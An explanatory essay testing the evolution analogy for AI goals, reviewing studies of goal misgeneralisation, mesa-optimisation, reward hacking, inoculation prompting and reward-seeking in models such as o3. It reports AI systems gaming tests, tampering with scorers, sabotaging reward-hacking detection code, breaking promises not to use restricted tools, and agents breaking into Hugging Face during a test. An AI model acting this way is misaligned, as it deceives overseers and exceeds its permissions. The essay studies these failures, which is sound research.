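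An attention layer computes the same kind of sum. It multiplies a "query" from the new item by a "key" from each earlier item, then adds up the earlier items' "values", weighted by these products. If the keys and the query are the inputs and the values are the outputs, the layer's result is the prediction after one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist for a simplified attention layer without the softmax, a standard operation.

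In one example, the pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the new input is 4 and the step size is 0.1. The products of x and y add up to 28, so W becomes 0.1 × 28/3, or about 0.93, and the prediction is 3.7, while the correct answer is 8. A second layer can take another step, which raises the prediction to 5.7.

The proof shows only that a transformer could work like this. To test whether training would produce one that does, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on thousands of random problems of this type, each with ten examples. The trained single-layer network made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched those they had worked out by hand. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

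They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. The label fits a network with many layers better than one with a single layer, which computes only one weighted sum. The internal objective of fitting the examples in the prompt serves the base objective of predicting the next output, so there is no mismatch of the kind the analogy would lead one to expect. Taufeeque and colleagues also object that such a network is not an agent. It is more like the simulated organisms whose inherited networks let them learn during their lives, except that it learns within a single prompt.

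Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models learn this way. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that these models use similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that the evidence comes from networks trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire the ability as a by-product of predicting text. It also points out that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, while the sum above would be the same in any order.

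This objection is strongest against gradient descent that averages over all the examples, because gradient descent that takes them one at a time does depend on their order. A stronger objection comes from the same paper's direct comparison of in-context learning with actual gradient descent on the same examples. In real language models of several sizes, the two behaved differently. The small transformers therefore show that training can produce a learning algorithm inside a network, but they are weak evidence about which algorithm a large language model uses.

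### The agent that runs past the coin

The Sokoban agent and the small transformers have internal objectives close to the ones their developers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) looked for agents that stay competent in new conditions but pursue a different goal from the intended one. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent in the maze with red doors was an imaginary example of it.

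The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates new levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising them. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places. It still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

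The coin had some effect on the agent's behavior. The agent missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated an agent would if the coin were invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, found that a standard agent did 3.63% better than its baseline and suggested that this gain might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen.

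This game matches the story about sugar more closely than CoinRun does, because the keys went from scarce to plentiful. The agent trying to collect pictures of keys is like the oystercatcher trying to sit on a giant egg. Someone reasoning from the analogy would have expected roughly this behaviour in both games, although the researchers designed the games to produce it.

### A goal or a habit

The CoinRun agent may have no goal, only a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way. Langosco and colleagues ran one test relevant to this. Their training method produces an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers replaced the wall with one the agent could pass through, it ran through and kept going all 114 times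 it got there.

The actor was therefore not trying to reach the wall, the place that the critic rated highest. Its behavior fits a habit of moving right at least as well as a goal of getting as far right as possible. A better test would be a level where the agent has to walk a long way left before it can reach the right-hand end. An agent with the goal should take the detour, while an agent with only the habit should get stuck.

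Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how goal-directed an agent is. On a small grid, they calculated the probability that a path came from an agent seeking some square rather than from an arbitrary policy. The probability was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to where the goal had been in training, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

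The calculation is impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun. It also classifies agents by their behaviour alone, so a simple rule that always leads to the same corner would count as goal-seeking. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it.

An agent that searches for ways to reach the wrong goal is more dangerous than one with only a habit, because the habit works only in levels similar to those in training. People who use the evolution analogy as a warning fear systems that plan and skilfully pursue the wrong goal, and these experiments do not show one. The Sokoban agent plans, but its goal is very nearly the intended one, and the CoinRun agent does the wrong thing skilfully, but there is no comparable evidence that it plans.

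### Varying the training levels

The mistake in CoinRun was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in new ones, and that raising that share helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original result and then varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level. This was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one.

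Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The agent did better as the region grew, but it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was.

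*CoinRun* describes another remedy, in which the agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, but without any information about rewards there. That agent learned to go to the coin. It needed experience of levels where the two goals required different behavior, but its developers did not have to tell it which goal they meant there.

Unlike natural selection, developers can invent unfamiliar conditions and add them to training, and in these games a little variety made a large difference. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the reward in training was a yellow line. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Varying only the line's position would not have revealed that the agent was following the colour.

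## Language models trained on rewards

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which started with random weights and learned everything from its reward, a language model learns from a large part of what people have written before it is trained on rewards. Researchers disagree about whether this difference makes the evolution analogy less useful, and recent experiments test some of the analogy's predictions.

### Predicting text, then earning rewards

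Developers first train a network to predict the next token of existing text. If the network gives the actual next token a probability of 25%, its loss is 2 bits, and at 50% the loss falls to 1 bit. To predict well, the network has to learn facts, grammar and how different people think and talk, since a doctor and an internet troll would finish the same sentence differently.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests.

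Natural selection resembles the second stage, training on rewards, more than the first, learning to imitate human text. Human evolution had no equivalent of that first stage. Children do imitate adults, but they do so within a lifetime, and selection had already shaped the adults. Selection had to build human drives out of much simpler ones, whereas reward training starts with a model that can already describe and imitate almost any human motive.

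In Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist, Doomimir, makes the usual argument from human evolution, which he calls the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence. The optimist, Simplicia, answers that selection gave very sparse feedback, based on which genes spread and not on which behaviours were good, so human drives depended on accidents of the ancestral environment. Text prediction, she says, gives feedback on every word. She guesses that the simplest program that predicts web text is just a predictor, not a schemer that steers towards text that is easy to predict.

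Doomimir points out that developers then immediately apply reinforcement learning. Simplicia replies that they often penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here r is the reward, π is the model's current way of answering, π₀ is the way it answered before reward training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how much π differs from π₀. Raising the probability of an answer from 10% to 50% gives a divergence of about 0.5, while raising it from one in a million to 50% gives about 6.2. The penalty for strange behaviour is therefore larger, but only about twelve times larger in this example, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

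Simplicia also assumes that models get most of their abilities from text and that developers use a little reinforcement learning to steer them. This has become less true since Davis wrote the dialogue in 2024. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, and some methods for training models to reason leave out the penalty.

### Four predictions about the result

Reward training might produce a model that seeks reward, seeks a proxy, follows heuristics tied to particular contexts, or acts out a character it learned from text. All four kinds of model could behave identically in training. They should behave differently if their beliefs about their graders change or if they meet an unfamiliar situation.

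| The model | If it comes to believe that graders want something else | In an unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | It does what it now thinks they want | It looks for signs of a grader, and is hard to predict if it finds none |
| Seeks a proxy, such as passing tests | It keeps pursuing the proxy | It pursues the proxy skilfully |
| Follows context-bound heuristics | It carries on as before | It uses a heuristic only where something resembles training |
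| Acts out a character | It changes only if the character would | It does what the character would do |

The analogy most naturally predicts that a model trained on rewards will pursue a proxy for reward rather than reward itself, because hardly any humans pursue fitness. A model that sought reward would be closer to its base objective than people are to theirs. It would still be a problem for developers, because they use reward to stand for something else that they want.

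Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward-seeking is not the default result of reinforcement learning. A simple form of the training rule is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a)}{\partial \theta}$$

where a is the answer the model gave, r is its reward and α is the learning rate. Suppose a model gives either of two answers with equal probability, and θ is the log odds of the first. If the model gives the first answer and earns a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.4 raises that answer's probability from 50% to about 55%. The reward affects only the size of the change. The model need not observe the reward, represent it or want it.

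Turner describes reward as shaping a model's thinking by strengthening whatever computations led to a rewarded action. Tooby and Cosmides made much the same argument about fitness when they called organisms adaptation-executers. Turner rejects evolution as a guide to training but, like people who use the analogy, he thinks the objective a system is optimized for doesn't automatically become the system's own goal.

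The rule also cannot strengthen an answer that the model never gives. This helps to explain a result in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026). The paper describes a test environment where a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its solution. When as little as 1% of the worked examples in earlier training contained cheating, models learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning then made them cheat more, and they also cheated in other domains.

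Turner's argument doesn't rule out that a model could learn to seek reward. If a model gets a high score by reasoning about what its grader checks, training strengthens that reasoning like any other. *Demand characteristics*, an online essay, argues that language models are especially likely to learn to seek reward because they start reward training with background knowledge of how it works. It compares them to volunteers in a psychology experiment who guess its purpose and adjust their behaviour to match.

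### Cheating on code and misbehaving elsewhere

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat in one setting affects behaviour in others. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, in its prompt or through additional training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, which they chose from Anthropic's own training because these cheats worked on them. One cheat was to make a program exit early in a way that the test software counted as a pass.

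One language model trained on rewards learned to cheat and then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats but not in longer tasks where it acted as an agent.

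The researchers repeated the training with one change, a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

The rewards and the cheating were much the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference. The result favours the prediction about characters. In human writing, someone who cheats against instructions is often untrustworthy in other ways, while someone who has permission to cheat is not. By contrast, what people associate with cannibals could not have made Wade's cannibalistic flour beetles worse in other respects.

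Other researchers have had mixed results. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both the misalignment and its reduction by inoculation prompting, with four or five training runs for each condition. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute, used publicly available models and found weaker effects. A commenter on their post noted that a prompt asking the model to cheat produced the highest average misalignment, apparently the opposite of Anthropic's result. But most of the rates were low and the error bars were wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that a model can learn to cheat without becoming broadly malicious.

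*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to teach a model that cheating was acceptable through documents instead of the prompt. In tests, the model seemed to have absorbed the belief, but learning to cheat still made it misaligned. Documents did change what the model learned when they introduced a new association instead of overriding an old one. Perhaps the link between cheating and bad character is so common in the original training text that a few more documents cannot undo it.

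### Misbehaviour that depends on the setting

A model may also pass standard tests because its misbehaviour now appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions, but it sometimes did when the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea. For example, 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none for a user bored on a road trip.

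Mixing ordinary helpful conversations with examples of insecure code produced larger effects. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When prompted to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, including to questions unrelated to programming. Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness, since prompts that resembled the original inoculation could bring the misbehaviour back, even if they meant the opposite.

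These results combine two of the predictions. A cue that resembles training triggers the behaviour, as it would trigger a heuristic, but the behaviour is much broader than anything in the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in some contexts. They mostly trained models by having them imitate examples, not by giving them rewards, and found less of this effect when the examples came from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning.

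### Models that side with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed a more direct test of whether models seek reward. It resembles the experiments on rats, because it changes what a model believes an action will earn without letting it practise the action:

1. The researchers train one copy of a model on invented news articles and textbooks which imply that graders reward one style of code and users prefer another.
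2. They train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

Both sets of documents mention both styles, so any effect from merely making a style more salient to the model should largely cancel out. In each copy, a model will follow the preference of whichever group it favors, users or graders.

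The team applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with graders over users and developers. In another test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish its task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

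| Version of o3 | Documents say graders reward finishing the task | Documents say graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the main change was that it became honest when it believed graders wanted honesty. A fixed habit, or a goal of finishing the task regardless of what graders thought, would not have produced this change. The result is therefore evidence for reward-seeking, which the evolution analogy did not lead people to expect.

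Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking depends on context, so a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat. Their definition covers both models that value reward for itself and models that seek it to protect another goal, like the schemers in Carlsmith's thought experiment. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that cheating alone does not prove reward-seeking, since a model may skip difficult tests out of habit. However, two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat sided with graders more than before, one strongly and the other much less.

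A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not reveal what determines the model's actions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how often o3 reasoned about grading or oversight that the task description did not include. During the same reinforcement learning, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase. In one scenario, o3's reasoning stayed about the same length but mentioned oversight more often.

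Safety training had uneven effects on reasoning about oversight and on misaligned actions. In a scenario about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario where high scores would block the model's release, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the improvement in the first scenario came from better motives or from the model no longer writing down its reasoning about oversight. They confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT turns they sampled from ordinary use.

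Some people who saw o3's reasoning thought it was simply trying to maximise its reward on each task. A commenter in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects this, saying "we can't tell what it is". A model with a long-term goal could reason about graders in the same way.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were supposed to be doing a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' reasoning for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had been sharing messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

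According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to their tasks, or passwords and computing resources. Many had already found a way to cheat and wrongly feared that the scorer would disqualify them for it. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

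This concern with scoring fits both reward-seeking and a proxy such as passing the test, but some of the agents' behavior fits neither very well. A few agents ended their own runs to collect information about the scorer for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this, unless it thought its run had already failed. The investigators also found that some agents refused to take part and others helped without benefiting.

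Brennan and colleagues point out that these observations do not show how the agents acquired their behaviour. The investigators saw what the agents did and wrote during one week, but did not change the agents' training to test its effect. The incident is good evidence that a concern with scoring can lead to serious harm, but the controlled experiments are stronger evidence of where that concern comes from.

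### Character training against reward

If reward training brings out characters that models learned from text, developers might be able to protect a good character by strengthening it first. Khursheed, Morris and Roger tried this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) with OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-20b. They trained it to follow a short constitution that required it to be honest, avoid harm and never game a test, and then rewarded it for breaking the rules.

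In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Without character training, the model's rate of seriously harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached only 60% by then, but after 120 steps they gave harmful answers about as often as the model without character training. When the researchers also rewarded the character-trained models for following the constitution on other requests, the rate still reached 65%.

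The training changed how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The ordinary model did this in 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as only a technical problem. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution did not restore their refusals.

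After training that rewarded cheating on code, the character-trained models still cheated less than the ordinary model on a set of written tasks unlike those in training. Reward therefore overrode the character where the two directly conflicted, but had less effect elsewhere. Khursheed and colleagues also found that explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference. They found that character training slowed the first kind of training about as much without the rule against harm as with it, so the delay did not depend on the model having learned that rule.

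### A model that knows how it is trained

Language models learn from text about reward, graders and their developers' intentions before reward training begins, whereas early humans had no concept of genes. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it could make alignment easier or harder.

A language model's understanding of human concepts could help because developers do not have to build the intended goal from nothing. A model that can explain what its developers mean by honesty already has some internal representation of it, and training only has to make the model act on that representation. Barnett and colleagues expect training to work much like an upbringing. In their example, a person who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

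But the model also has a concept of its grader, and can score higher by acting on it. Suppose a grader judges 95 out of 100 tasks as its developers would, and rewards the wrong answer on the other five. A model that does what the developers want scores 95, while a model that works out what the grader rewards scores 100, so training favours the second model. If the developers later correct the grader, both models score 100, so training no longer favours reward-seeking but doesn't remove it either.

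Moving the coin during training corrected the CoinRun agent because the wrong goal then earned less. Developers cannot correct a reward-seeking model this way, because it pursues whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training may therefore teach such a model only what graders reward in particular situations. The model would also do well on alignment tests whenever it could tell what the testers were looking for.

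Human evolution gives little guidance on which of these effects will be stronger, because selection has barely acted on people who know about genes. The nearest comparison is an employee who understands how their performance is measured. Some such employees try to do what the employer wants and others try to raise their scores, and employers often cannot tell them apart.

### Whether the analogy can be wrong

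Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison with evolution to support an untestable theory that a trained AI will have strange goals and will act on them once it is powerful enough. If today's models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training has made them look friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies could likewise be generous or be planning to poison everyone, but that the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

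They have a commercial interest in this dispute because Mechanize depends on the AI progress that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. This is a reason to check their claims, but it does not refute them.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence about existing models in their book's online supplement, including cases of models blackmailing people in staged scenarios, cheating on coding tasks or flattering users excessively. Barnett and colleagues say that people do all these things too, so the cases fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. But this theory is also hard to refute, because people have done so many things. A commenter on the essay added that human motives can also be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence could be a disaster.

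Another commenter argued that some dangers follow from logic and may not appear until models are much more capable. If researchers deliberately produce a dangerous behaviour, sceptics can dismiss the experiment as artificial. This is a fair reason not to demand a demonstration of the final catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues say they do not ask for one; they ask for some prediction about present systems that could turn out to be false.

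Specific versions of the analogy make testable predictions. The prediction that models would pursue proxies rather than reward itself was wrong about the late version of o3, at least in the tests of coding and promises. The weaker prediction that models would do something other than what their developers intended was right, but several rival theories also make it. The effect of inoculation prompting distinguishes the theories most clearly, and an account based on characters explains it better than one based on evolution.

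Barnett and colleagues' own predictions also have a mixed record. They wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. The Hugging Face incident fits this prediction, since it was reward hacking on a much larger scale. They also argued that developers make models safer by releasing them and correcting the problems they notice. Kraus (2025) likewise notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and change the process. He still thinks it is too early for sceptics to claim victory, because nobody knows how difficult alignment will be.

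*The Standard Analogy* ends with a disagreement about how precise alignment has to be. Doomimir supposes that a good future requires specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, which a random guess would get right about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and says present methods might supply a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects an approximation would preserve much of what people value. Researchers can measure how far current models' behaviour departs from what developers want, but they cannot learn from these experiments how large a departure people could survive if the model were far more powerful.
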